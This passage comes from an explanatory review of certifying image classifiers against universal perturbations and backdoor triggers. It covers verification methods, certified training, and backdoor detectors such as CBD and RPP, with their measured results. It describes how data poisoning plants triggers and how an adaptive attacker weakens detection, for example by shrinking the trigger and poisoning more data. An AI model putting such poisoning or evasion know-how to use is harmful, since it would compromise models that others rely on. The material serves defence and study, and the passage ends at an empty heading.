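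### The mixed-integer program

With 100 images and ten labels there are 900 bounds, and a trigger may have hundreds of entries. Zeng and colleagues search for the worst one with a mixed-integer program. Its unknowns are:

- $\delta$, the shared trigger, with every entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$;
- $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if wrong label $j$ has the lowest bound for image $i$, and 0 otherwise;
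- $q_i$, which is 1 if the bounds still prove that the network classifies image $i$ correctly, and 0 otherwise.

The program minimizes the average of the $q_i$. For each image, exactly one $s_{ij}$ must be 1, and further constraints make sure that it belongs to the label with the lowest bound. The selected bound then determines $q_i$ through

$$-\tau(1-q_i)\;\le\;\sum_{j\neq y_i}s_{ij}\,(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij})\;\le\;\tau q_i ,$$

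where $\tau$ is a constant larger than any of the bounds can be. If the lowest bound is positive, the right-hand inequality rules out $q_i=0$. If it is negative, the left-hand inequality rules out $q_i=1$. If it is exactly zero, both values are possible, and the minimization picks 0, so the image counts as lost.

For $n$ images and $K$ labels, there are $n$ variables $q_i$ and $n(K-1)$ variables $s_{ij}$, or $nK$ in all. With 100 images and ten labels, that is 1,000 variables. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the linear bounds have replaced all the ReLUs. An exact encoding would need up to one integer variable for every ReLU on every image, or up to 300,000 for a network with 3,000 ReLUs and the same 100 images. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables.

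The defender can shrink the program further by leaving out images that already have a sample-wise certificate, since no trigger in the ball can succeed on them. The final result is therefore at least as high as the sample-wise result from the same bounds.

The solver finds the exact minimum, so all the imprecision comes from the linear bounds. The vector it returns is the worst case under those bounds and may not fool the network itself.

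### From a batch to the population

The result so far is a statement about one batch of images. A defender wants to know about images that the network hasn't seen yet. Let $A(\delta)$ be the probability that the network is right about a random new image after the attacker adds $\delta$, and let $c$ be the certified accuracy on a random batch of $n$ images. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

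$$A(\delta)\ge c-t\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ in the ball},$$

where $t$ is the solution of

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac4n\ln\frac1\xi .$$

For 90% confidence, $\xi$ is 0.1 and the error term $t$ is:

| Images | Error term $t$ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

The proof considers only one vector, $\delta^*$, the one that does the most damage over the whole population. This avoids a much larger correction for the infinitely many vectors in the ball. The solver's vector would otherwise be a problem because it is selected using the batch's images, so the accuracy measured with it on that batch is not a fair estimate of the accuracy elsewhere.

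Nobody knows what $\delta^*$ is, but it depends only on the network and the population, and not on the images that the defender happens to draw. For this fixed vector, the batch is like $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Write $\hat A(\delta^*)$ for the network's accuracy on the batch with $\delta^*$ added. It exceeds the true value $A(\delta^*)$ by more than $t$ with a probability of at most $\xi$. Otherwise,

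$$c\;\le\;\hat A(\delta^*)\;\le\;A(\delta^*)+t\;\le\;A(\delta)+t .$$

The inequality on the left holds because $c$ is a valid lower bound for every vector in the ball, including $\delta^*$. The one on the right holds because no vector does more damage than $\delta^*$. (The original proof follows the certified accuracy at $\delta^*$ instead of the actual accuracy, but the steps are the same.)

The formula for $t$ comes from Bennett's inequality, using the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. The simpler Hoeffding's inequality gives slightly better values, 0.107 for 100 images and 0.034 for 1,000. An exact binomial calculation is better still when $c$ is high. If 95 of 100 images survive the worst vector, Zeng and colleagues' formula guarantees 83.5% for the population, compared with about 91% from the binomial calculation.

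In their example, a small MNIST network with ordinary training had an accuracy of at least 84.73% against every shared vector of up to 6/255, based on 1,000 images and with 90% confidence. If the ten classes are equally common, the earlier formula limits the attack success rate to $0.1527/0.9$, so no trigger of that size can send more than about 17% of images from the other classes to its target.

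The defender can divide the images into several small sets instead of fitting them all into one large program. Xu and Singh prove that the average certified accuracy over these sets is a valid lower bound for the sets taken together, because the vector that is worst for the whole collection can't do more damage to any one set than that set's own worst vector. The total number of images then determines the error term. Splitting makes the bound less precise, because the attacker in the calculation may use a different vector for each set. Putting images A and B into separate sets would reduce their certified accuracy from 50% to 0%.

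The images must be clean, correctly labeled and drawn independently from the distribution the network will be used on. If a label is wrong, the calculation may count the attacker's answer as correct. If an image already contains a trigger, the ball is centered on the triggered image instead of the clean one. If the images come from a different distribution, such as daytime photographs for a network used at night, they provide little evidence of the network's accuracy in use.

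Training images are also unsuitable, because the network's weights and $\delta^*$ both depend on them. A customer who bought the network from a stranger should therefore collect the test images independently of the supplier.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with sample-wise certification using the same program for the bounds. They took 100 random images and averaged over three runs. In adversarial training, the trainer alters the training images with an attack so that the network learns to resist it. These are some of the certified accuracies:

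| Dataset and network | Training | Radius | Sample-wise | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small | Ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-small | Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | Ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
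| MNIST, Conv-big | Adversarial | 32/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

Accounting for the shared trigger helped most at intermediate radii, by up to 12.7 percentage points. At small radii, most images already have a sample-wise certificate, so there is little left to gain. At large radii, the bounds for the larger networks are so loose that a single vector can make those bounds fail on every image at once.

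Zeng and colleagues also ran three algorithms that search for universal perturbations against the adversarially trained MNIST networks. The accuracy under attack was always higher than the certified accuracy, as a sound certificate requires. The true worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two, so the zeros don't mean that a trigger can fool these networks on every image.

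They then compared ways of training a network to resist universal perturbations. In universal adversarial training, the trainer alters all the images with one shared vector. Interval bound training instead computes interval bounds on the network's scores during training and rewards weights for which the right label's lower bound exceeds the other labels' upper bounds. These are the results for ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10 at two radii, with the largest loss of accuracy that any of the three attacks caused:

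| Training | Certified at 16/255 | Loss under attack | Certified at 80/255 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33% | 0.4 points | 0% | 72.6 points |
| Adversarial | 30.67% | 0.1 points | 0% | 3.6 points |
| Universal adversarial | 28.99% | 0.1 points | 0% | 1.5 points |
| Interval bound | 95.66% | 0.05 points | 40.67% | 1.2 points |

Interval bound training does so well because it tightens the bounds as well as making the network more robust. At 16/255, the attacks had hardly any effect on any of the networks, so the difference between 0.33% and 95.66% comes mainly from how much can be proved with the bounds.

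These numbers are hard to reconcile with other results. Every network in this comparison had a clean accuracy of about 99% at 16/255, but when Xu and Singh tested interval bound training on CIFAR-10 at only 8/255, clean accuracy was 48.9% and certified accuracy 39.1%. The 30.67% for adversarial training is also odd, given the 0% for the same architecture at 3/255. The paper does not explain these differences. Scores near 99% would be unsurprising if the images came from the training set, but the paper doesn't say that they did. The large lead of interval bound training is probably real, since it appears at both radii, but the method is unlikely to reach 95.66% on new photographs.

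Zeng and colleagues report 0% certified accuracy at the larger radius for both universal and ordinary adversarial training, although they also write that universal training can achieve higher certified accuracy there. The universally trained network did lose less accuracy under attack.

They didn't certify any ImageNet networks. The integer program stays the same size for a larger network, but the linear bounds take a lot of computation and become looser.

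### Choosing the bounds for several images together

Auto_LiRPA computes the bounds for each image separately, and only the integer program accounts for the shared trigger. Banerjee and Singh (2024) show in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that this loses precision. Their tool, RACoon, chooses the slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines for several images at once.

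Suppose the lead is $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)-0.2$ for image A and $0.3-d$ for image B, with $d$ between −1 and 1. No single $d$ breaks both images. Image B survives if $d$ is below 0.3, and at 0.3 or more the lead for A is at least 0.1. A proof has to replace the ReLU with a line $\alpha d$, and the choice of slope matters:

| Slope | Bound for A | Lowest value for A alone | Certified accuracy with a shared $d$ |
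|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.2$ | −0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | $d-0.2$ | −1.2 | 50% |

A method that is applied to A alone selects a slope of 0 because that gives the higher minimum. The bound for A is then negative everywhere, and $d=1$ also breaks B. With a slope of 1, the bound for A is positive above 0.2 and the bound for B is positive below 0.3, so at least one is positive for every $d$.

RACoon finds such slopes by taking a weighted average of the bounds, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that add up to 1. If the average is positive for every trigger in the ball, then at least one of the bounds is positive for every trigger. The lowest value of the average has a simple formula:

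$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2-\epsilon\,\|\lambda_1a_1+\lambda_2a_2\|_1 .$$

Opposing coefficients cancel inside the norm. In the example, equal weights and a slope of 1 remove $d$ completely and leave an average of 0.05, which proves that no shared trigger breaks both images. The program adjusts the weights and slopes together by gradient descent. Stopping before it reaches the best values weakens the certificate but never invalidates it.

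There are far too many possible groups of images to try them all, so RACoon first sets aside the images that have a sample-wise certificate. It then takes up to about ten of the others that came closest to having one, refines the bounds for small groups of these images, and gives all the bounds to an integer program similar to the earlier one.

Banerjee and Singh tested it on ten sets of 20 images for MNIST and ten sets of ten images for CIFAR-10. COLT and DiffAI, like interval bound training (IBP), are training methods that improve certification. These are some of the certified accuracies, with MNIST radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

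| Dataset and network | Training | Radius | Sample-wise | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
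| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

On some networks, sharing the trigger gave no improvement until RACoon also chose the bounds jointly. The largest gain over the earlier method was 22 points. With suitable training, ConvBig reached a certified accuracy of over 80% on MNIST even without sharing the trigger, which suggests that size isn't the only obstacle for large networks.

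RACoon took less than 12 seconds on each of these sets. But the ten sets of ten contain only 100 images, so the population guarantee for the CIFAR-10 network IBPSmall is about 27.5%, not 39%. Banerjee and Singh say that their method does not scale to ImageNet either.

### Tracking differences and splitting cases

RaVeN, another 2024 verifier, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, also compares several runs of one network, and it tightens the bounds by tracking the difference between two runs at each neuron. When both runs receive the same trigger, the input difference is known exactly, since $(x_1+\delta)-(x_2+\delta)=x_1-x_2$. RaVeN can then carry bounds on the difference through the layers. For instance, if a ReLU receives a negative input in both runs, both outputs are 0, so their difference is also 0.

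*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose and bounds each case separately. The cases usually depend on whether the input to some ReLU is positive or negative, because the ReLU is exactly linear in either case.

In the earlier example with the lead $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(1+2d)$, the split comes at $d=-0.5$. The lead is 2 below that point and $1-2d$ above it. The program can now prove that the lead is positive for every $d$ below 1/2, which is the exact limit. With a single line, it could prove this only up to 1/3. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 ReLUs can produce more than a million. Suresh and colleagues report substantially more precise results than earlier methods on a range of datasets and networks.

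*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its program, SABRE, splits on whether the difference between a neuron's values in two runs is positive or negative. On 817 problems, it solved more cases, and faster, than methods that split on a single run's input.

These problems concerned global robustness, not universal perturbations. A network is globally robust if any two inputs in a stated region that differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the l-infinity norm produce scores that differ by at most some limit $\eta$. If this holds for every label's score, a trigger of size $\epsilon$ can't change the label of any input whose top score exceeds the next highest by more than $2\eta$, provided that both versions of the input lie in the region. Such a proof would need no random sample of images, but it is much more demanding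 because it covers every input in the region, including ones that don't depict anything recognizable.

Fukuda and colleagues note that SABRE remains incomplete. They did not test it on shared triggers, but splitting on differences could plausibly help with them too.

### Training a network to be certifiable

Since training affects the bounds so much, a supplier who wants a good certificate can train for one. Interval bound training and its successors assume that the attacker chooses a new vector for each image, which costs more clean accuracy than a shared trigger requires. CITRUS, the training method that Xu and Singh propose, tries to avoid some of this loss. It works as follows:

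1. Take a batch of five images and compute, for each one, a vector that tends to fool the network on it.
2. Add each vector to the other four images, but not to the image it came from.
3. Draw a small box around each altered image and compute interval bounds on the network's scores over that box.
4. Adjust the weights so that the right label does better within these bounds.

The training doesn't need to remove a vector that fools the network on only one image, because that vector is no use as a universal perturbation. If a vector fools the network on two images, it will probably be close to one of the vectors that CITRUS tries on other images.

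When Xu and Singh included each image's own vector instead of leaving it out, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

They compared CITRUS with SABR and TAPS, two recent certified training methods, and with a version of universal adversarial training that uses a separate vector for each class. They certified the networks with RACoon on the full test sets, in sets of five images:

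| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CITRUS | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CITRUS | 83.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Universal adversarial | 94.9% | 1.5% |
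| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CITRUS | 35.6% | 26.3% |

CITRUS had the highest clean accuracy of the certified training methods in all five of Xu and Singh's settings, and the highest certified accuracy in three. But it took 1,185 minutes to train for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with about 238 for SABR. Certifying one network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set took another 11 hours.

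These certificates are strong enough to be useful on MNIST. A certified accuracy of 95.6% at a radius of 0.3 means that no shared trigger within that radius can succeed on more than about 5% of the test images from the other classes. The certificates are much weaker on CIFAR-10, where they limit the attack success rate at 8/255 only to about 67%, partly because the network misclassifies more than a third of the images even without a trigger. Universal adversarial training keeps clean accuracy high, but almost nothing can be proved about the resulting network's robustness to shared triggers.

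The small boxes used in training cover only part of the ball of allowed triggers, so only running the verifier on the finished weights can certify the model. The method assumes that the attacker adds the same vector to every input. Xu and Singh warn that it could give users a false sense of security if attackers can compute a new change for each input.

### Smoothing a finished model behind a denoiser

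A defender can also avoid linear bounds by smoothing the finished model, which means adding Gaussian noise to copies of the test input and taking a majority vote over the model's predictions. The formula by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then gives a certified l2 radius, whatever the underlying classifier. A model trained on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, so its votes may be too split to certify a useful radius.

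According to Xu and Singh, Salman and colleagues solved this problem in 2020 by putting a specially trained denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser tries to remove the noise from each noisy copy of the image before the unchanged classifier processes it. Later work used autoencoders and diffusion models as denoisers. Like the method of Zeng and colleagues, this approach needs no information about how the classifier was trained. It doesn't need the classifier's weights either, because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

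The proof applies to a new classifier made up of the noise, the denoiser, the original model and the vote. As with other smoothed models, the defender has to deploy this whole combination, and its certificates have a small chance of error. The linear bounds and the integer program, by contrast, give a result for the batch with no chance of error. The proof holds even if the denoiser is untrustworthy, because the theorem allows any function between the noise and the vote. A bad denoiser only makes the answers less accurate or the certified radii smaller.

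Smoothing can make a backdoored model usable, whereas linear bounds can only fail to certify it. If a small trigger fools the original model on most images, no sound method can certify high accuracy for that model. But random noise seldom resembles the trigger, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors fool a network far less often than a universal perturbation of the same l2 norm. The smoothed classifier may therefore give stable and correct answers even though the original model still contains the backdoor.

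The size of the noise again limits which triggers the defender can cover. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5/255 changes the image by about 1.09 in l2 norm. With a noise level of 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the certified radius is 1.16, just enough to cover that change. Covering the Narcissus trigger at full test-time strength with the same vote shares would require a noise level of about 4.5, on pixels whose values run from 0 to 1.

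Smoothing certifies each image separately, so its guarantee is no stronger when a backdoor attacker uses one trigger for all images. But it also covers patches and blended patterns that stay within the certified radius.

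## Can these certificates reveal that a model has been backdoored?

A certificate for a finished model supports the claim that no trigger up to some size works on it. A buyer who distrusts the supplier may instead want to show that somebody poisoned the model. Failure to obtain a certificate is poor evidence of poisoning, since loose bounds or universal perturbations that nobody planted can also prevent certification. Obtaining one doesn't clear the supplier either, since the model may have a backdoor with a larger trigger.

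To infer poisoning from a test result, the buyer needs to know how often clean models give the same result. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a verifier certifies none of those 10 but also fails to certify 30% of the clean models. It then fails on 297 clean models, so only about 3% of the models it fails to certify are backdoored. Detection methods therefore need a comparison with clean models, and they differ in where they get it.

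### Certified accuracy of poisoned networks

Zeng and colleagues applied their certificate for shared triggers to Conv-small, a small MNIST network, after poisoning 20% of its training images. One trigger was a faint blended pattern with an l-infinity norm of 5/255. Compared with the same network trained on clean data, the poisoned network's certified accuracy fell sharply before the radius reached 5/255.

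A trigger within 5/255 that works on nearly every image from the other nine classes leaves an accuracy of about 10%, so a sound certificate can't give a higher certified accuracy at that radius. The clean Conv-small still had a certified accuracy of 86.3% at 6/255. The backdoored model's certified accuracy can start to fall at a smaller radius, either because the bounds are loose or because a weaker copy of the trigger already works on some images.

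The result would be hard to interpret without the clean network. Conv-big, a larger network trained on clean MNIST images, had a certified accuracy of only 8.7% at 6/255, probably because the bounds were loose. A defender who saw only that figure might suspect a faint backdoor.

The other trigger was a BadNets patch with a norm of 255/255. Zeng and colleagues planted it by training a network from scratch on poisoned data and by fine-tuning a clean one. In both cases, certified accuracy looked the same as for the clean network. Useful certificates only cover perturbations with a small fraction of the patch's norm, so they can't reveal its effect.

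### Adversarial training on the suspect data

To detect larger triggers, Zeng and colleagues devised a variant for a defender who has the suspect training set:

1. Train ten networks on it with different random seeds, using adversarial training with changes of up to 16/255.
2. Give the networks 100 images of random noise, which avoids the need for clean images.
3. Compute certified accuracy separately for each class and average it over the ten networks.
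4. Look for a class whose value is much higher than the others.

Random noise has no correct label, so certified accuracy for a class presumably means the share of noise images that provably stay in that class. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, the target class's certified accuracy stood out from that of the other classes and increased with the share of poisoned images. Two other attacks, one with a smooth pattern and one with a nearly invisible trigger, gave similar results.

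In this test, high certified accuracy is the warning sign, whereas on MNIST the warning sign was low certified accuracy. This is because adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that small changes can't destroy, which makes a standard backdoor easier to learn. A change of 16/255 can't erase a bright patch, and in the poisoned data the patch predicts the target class very well. Zeng and colleagues cite *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) for this interaction.

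If the training data contain a large patch trigger, adversarial training may improve a network's certificate against faint triggers but also strengthen the backdoor.

The variant tests a dataset, so a customer who has only the finished network can't use it. It also can't find a backdoor that the attacker planted without poisoning the data. The certificates apply to the ten new networks and provide a number to compare between classes. Zeng and colleagues give no threshold for how far a class has to stand out and no false-alarm rate. A class might also stand out because it is easy to recognise.

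### Searching for patches and ruling them out

A defender who has only the network can look for the trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) does this without a proof. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images from the other classes to that label. The other labels serve as the clean comparison, so a label that needs a much smaller patch than the rest is probably the target class. However, the search may miss the smallest patch, and a trigger spread over the whole image may not produce an unusually small one.

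*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022), published before Zeng and colleagues' certificate for shared perturbations, presents a method for ruling out backdoor patches. The user chooses a target class, a patch shape such as 3 by 3 pixels, and a success rate. The method then tries to prove that no patch of that shape reaches the success rate, whatever its pixel values and position. A 3 by 3 patch can change only nine pixels, so this set of attacks is far smaller than an l-infinity ball that contains the same patches.

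The program checks a small batch of images at a time:

1. Draw $K$ random images, for example five.
2. Choose a position for the patch and treat its nine pixels as unknown values between 0 and 1, the same for all the images.
3. Compute linear bounds on the network's scores for each image. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which tracks a region containing all possible values instead of individual values.
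4. Ask a solver whether any patch could send every image in the batch to the target class.
5. Repeat for all 676 positions on a 28 by 28 image.

If the solver can't rule out a working patch, the program tests the solver's candidate on the real network. If that candidate fails, the program searches for a working patch by optimization. For each batch, it returns a proof that no patch works on all the images, a patch that works on all of them, or no answer.

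Pham and Sun use a hypothesis test to draw conclusions about a patch's success rate from results on batches. A patch with success rate $\theta$ works on all $K$ images in a random batch with probability $\theta^K$. If a patch has a 90% success rate, it works on all five images in about 59% of five-image batches, so at most 41% of batches can have no such patch. If the program proves that clearly more than 41% have none, it can conclude that no patch has a success rate of 90%.

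The test keeps drawing batches until the evidence is strong enough. For a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, it stopped after 95 batches for target class 0. That is the minimum for their settings, so the program must have proved every batch safe. For target class 2 it took 188 batches, and the test's formula implies that 55 of them had no proof. (Strictly, the 1% chance of a wrong conclusion applies only to patches with a success rate of about 90.3% or more, because the test allows a small margin around the 41%.)

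Pham and Sun tried this on six small MNIST networks, the largest with five hidden layers of 50 neurons. With batches of five and a 90% success rate, they verified three networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. Each of these four took between half an hour and eight hours, with ten processes running in parallel. Ruling out less reliable patches takes longer. With batches of ten and an 80% success rate, more than 89% of batches must have no working patch, and the test needs at least 206 batches even if every proof succeeds.

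One network that Pham and Sun trained on clean data still had working patches for target classes 2 and 5, with success rates of at least 80%. They suggest that universal perturbations explain this.

They also trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images had a white 3 by 3 square. The attack reached an 80% success rate on 33 of these networks, and for all 33 the search recovered exactly the white square, in about 50 seconds on average. The task was easier than a real investigation because the search used only images on which the square already worked. Finding the same square on mislabeled training images would be much stronger evidence of poisoning than a working patch alone.

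### A detector with a guarantee

The detector in *CBD* is guaranteed to flag certain backdoors. The defender needs the suspect network and a small set of clean labeled images, but no training data. The attacker may have controlled the whole training process.

The method relies on triggers that still work when someone adds noise to the image. Most noisy copies of a triggered image then receive the target class. If the trigger is small, the clean image is close to the triggered one, so some of its noisy copies receive the target class too. This happens to images of every class, and the target class therefore turns up unusually often. CBD measures this with a statistic called the local dominant probability:

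1. For each of the $K$ classes, choose one image that the network assigns to that class.
2. Make many noisy copies of each image (1,024 in the experiments) and record what share of them the network assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the $K$ images and take the largest average.

For example, take a network with four classes. If every noisy copy keeps its original label, each class has an average share of 0.25, which is the lowest possible value of the statistic. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies of the images from the other three classes to class 4, the average for class 4 is $(0.4+0.4+0.4+1)/4=0.55$.

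To learn which values are normal, the defender trains "shadow models" with the same architecture on the clean images and computes the statistic for each. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model's value exceeds at least 95 of theirs. The shadow models have little training data, and a few of them have very high values, so the defender may treat some of the highest as outliers. If the defender ignores 20, the suspect's value only has to exceed 76 of the remaining 80.

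Write $\tau$ for the resulting threshold and $\sigma$ for the noise level. Let $\Delta$ be the largest l2 change that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ images. Let $\pi$ be the smallest share of noisy copies that receive the target class, taken over the triggered versions of those images. CBD is certain to raise an alarm if

$$\Delta<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

The proof applies the randomized smoothing bound to the step from a triggered image back to the clean one. On the clean image, the target class keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Delta/\sigma)$. If this lower bound exceeds $\tau$ for every image, the average share also exceeds $\tau$.

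With a threshold of 0.45 and a noise level of 1, the guarantee covers triggers with an l2 norm below 1.77 if 95% of the noisy triggered copies receive the target class. If only 60% do, it covers norms below 0.38. An attacker who makes a trigger fainter without making it less reliable under noise therefore makes the backdoor easier to detect.

The guarantee covers only backdoors that meet its condition, so a model that raises no alarm may still be backdoored. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are compatible with the guarantee because they need not meet that condition. The proof doesn't require that anyone planted the trigger, so a natural perturbation that met the condition would also raise an alarm.

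A detector that always raised an alarm would catch every attack, so a useful guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms. CBD's limit assumes that, for any given value, a shadow model is at least as likely to exceed it as a clean model from another source. The assumption is plausible because outside models usually have more training data, and the measurements in *CBD* agree with it on all four datasets. But a defender who knows nothing about how a supplier trains its models can't verify it.

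Under this assumption, the average false alarm rate with 100 shadow models is at most about 6%. Ignoring 20 outliers raises this limit to about 25%.

The researchers tested the guarantee with 50 random triggers per dataset, each with an l2 norm of at most 0.75 and a success rate of at least 90%. A norm of 0.75 is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3.5/255. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs, and SVHN of house numbers.

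| Dataset | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and numbers of outliers, so a defender who has to choose the settings in advance may do worse. For a second set of tests, the researchers chose the noise level using only the shadow models. These are some of the results with 20 outliers ignored, alongside those for Neural Cleanse:

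| Dataset and trigger | Neural Cleanse, detected | CBD, detected | CBD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets square | 50% | 90% | 15% |
| GTSRB, blended | 20% | 95% | 35% |
| SVHN, BadNets square | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| SVHN, blended | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets square | 35% | 75% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 20% of the clean models for both GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and on 40% for SVHN. CBD raised none on GTSRB or SVHN but flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, about what the weaker limit allows. When CBD ignored no outliers, it raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10 either, but it detected only 50% of the models backdoored with BadNets squares. The guarantee covered only 5% of those models, because squares change the image too much.

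CBD doesn't detect WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the image, because noise disrupts the warp. For the same reason, a defender can disable WaNet by taking a vote over noisy copies of each input. In tests on GTSRB and SVHN, this quickly reduced the attack's success rate with little loss of accuracy. The researchers hope that detection and robustness certificates will eventually together cover all attacks, so that any backdoor is either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. They don't consider backdoors with several triggers or target classes.

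An honest supplier's training set might have too many images of one class, which could also raise the statistic. To check, the researchers trained 20 clean SVHN networks on balanced data and 20 on data with 4,400 extra images of one class. The statistic averaged 0.445 and 0.429, respectively, so the imbalance made no clear difference.

### Finding the poisoned images

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses noise, but to look for individual poisoned images in a training set. It focuses particularly on unbalanced datasets, where backdoors are easier to plant. In a version of MNIST with one large class and nine small ones, stamping the trigger on 18 images, or 0.3% of the data, gave the attack a success rate above 95%.

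RPP, short for randomized probability perturbation, works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary network on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor they contain.
2. Add noise to each training image three times. Each time, record the largest change in the probability of any class, then average the three numbers.
3. Compute the same score for 100 clean images from another source, and use the sixth lowest as the threshold.
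4. Flag every training image whose score is at or below the threshold.

A noise-resistant trigger should keep the network's answer stable, so poisoned images should have low scores. RPP takes its threshold from the lowest clean scores, so it flags roughly 5% of clean images by design. A list of flagged images is therefore not evidence that anyone poisoned the dataset.

Lin and colleagues claim that detection is certain when the trigger's l2 norm is at least a value $R$, which depends on the noise level, the threshold and the network's outputs. They assume that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image, and this held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images they checked on CIFAR-10. They also assume that the attacker can't interfere with the training procedure or the clean images used to set the threshold.

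However, their proof shows only that a detected trigger must be large, not that RPP detects every large trigger. It starts with an image whose score is below a given limit and deduces that the trigger's norm must be at least $R$, so a trigger smaller than $R$ escapes detection.

The paper presents measured detection rates as certification performance, so they aren't comparable with CBD's guaranteed rates. These are the ranges for BadNets triggers with an l2 norm of at least 0.8, over balanced and unbalanced versions of each dataset. ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

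| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8–100% | 1.2–23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4–99.9% | 5.9–29.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.3–100% | 2.0–31.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 84.5–96.7% | 11.6–24.6% |

RPP's theorem limits false positives to about 6% at these settings, but many of the measured rates are far higher. The theorem requires the clean images used to set the threshold to come from the same distribution as the clean images under inspection. When Lin and colleagues used clean images with the same imbalance as the training data, the rate on SVHN was between 2.9% and 11.6%, so a mismatch between the two distributions probably explains much of the excess. Another likely cause is that the preliminary network was trained on the images under inspection but not on those used to set the threshold, which would make its predictions more stable on the inspected images.

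Such error rates matter when few images are poisoned. If 150 of 50,000 images carry a trigger and RPP flags 20% of the clean ones, the flagged set contains nearly 10,000 clean images and at most 150 poisoned ones.

RPP still compared well with 12 defences without a guarantee. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, it flagged all the BadNets images and 9.2% of the clean ones. IBD-PSC, one of the strongest alternatives, flagged 85.4% and 12.0% respectively. Against the Narcissus attack, RPP flagged 67.4% of the poisoned images and 18.7% of the clean ones.

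Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about RPP, reduces the trigger's norm to below 0.8, and makes up for it by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP flagged 99.7% of these images on balanced CIFAR-10 data, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

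## Which training-time attacks does each certificate leave uncovered?

Every certificate covers a defined set of attacks. An attacker can escape it by using a trigger outside that set or by corrupting a part of the training process that must be intact for the certificate to hold.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov object to certification because not all backdoors act like universal perturbations, and a certificate in one metric does not protect against attacks that are small only in another. Abbasi and colleagues similarly define certification as a guarantee for "a restricted family of triggers".

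### Triggers outside a norm ball

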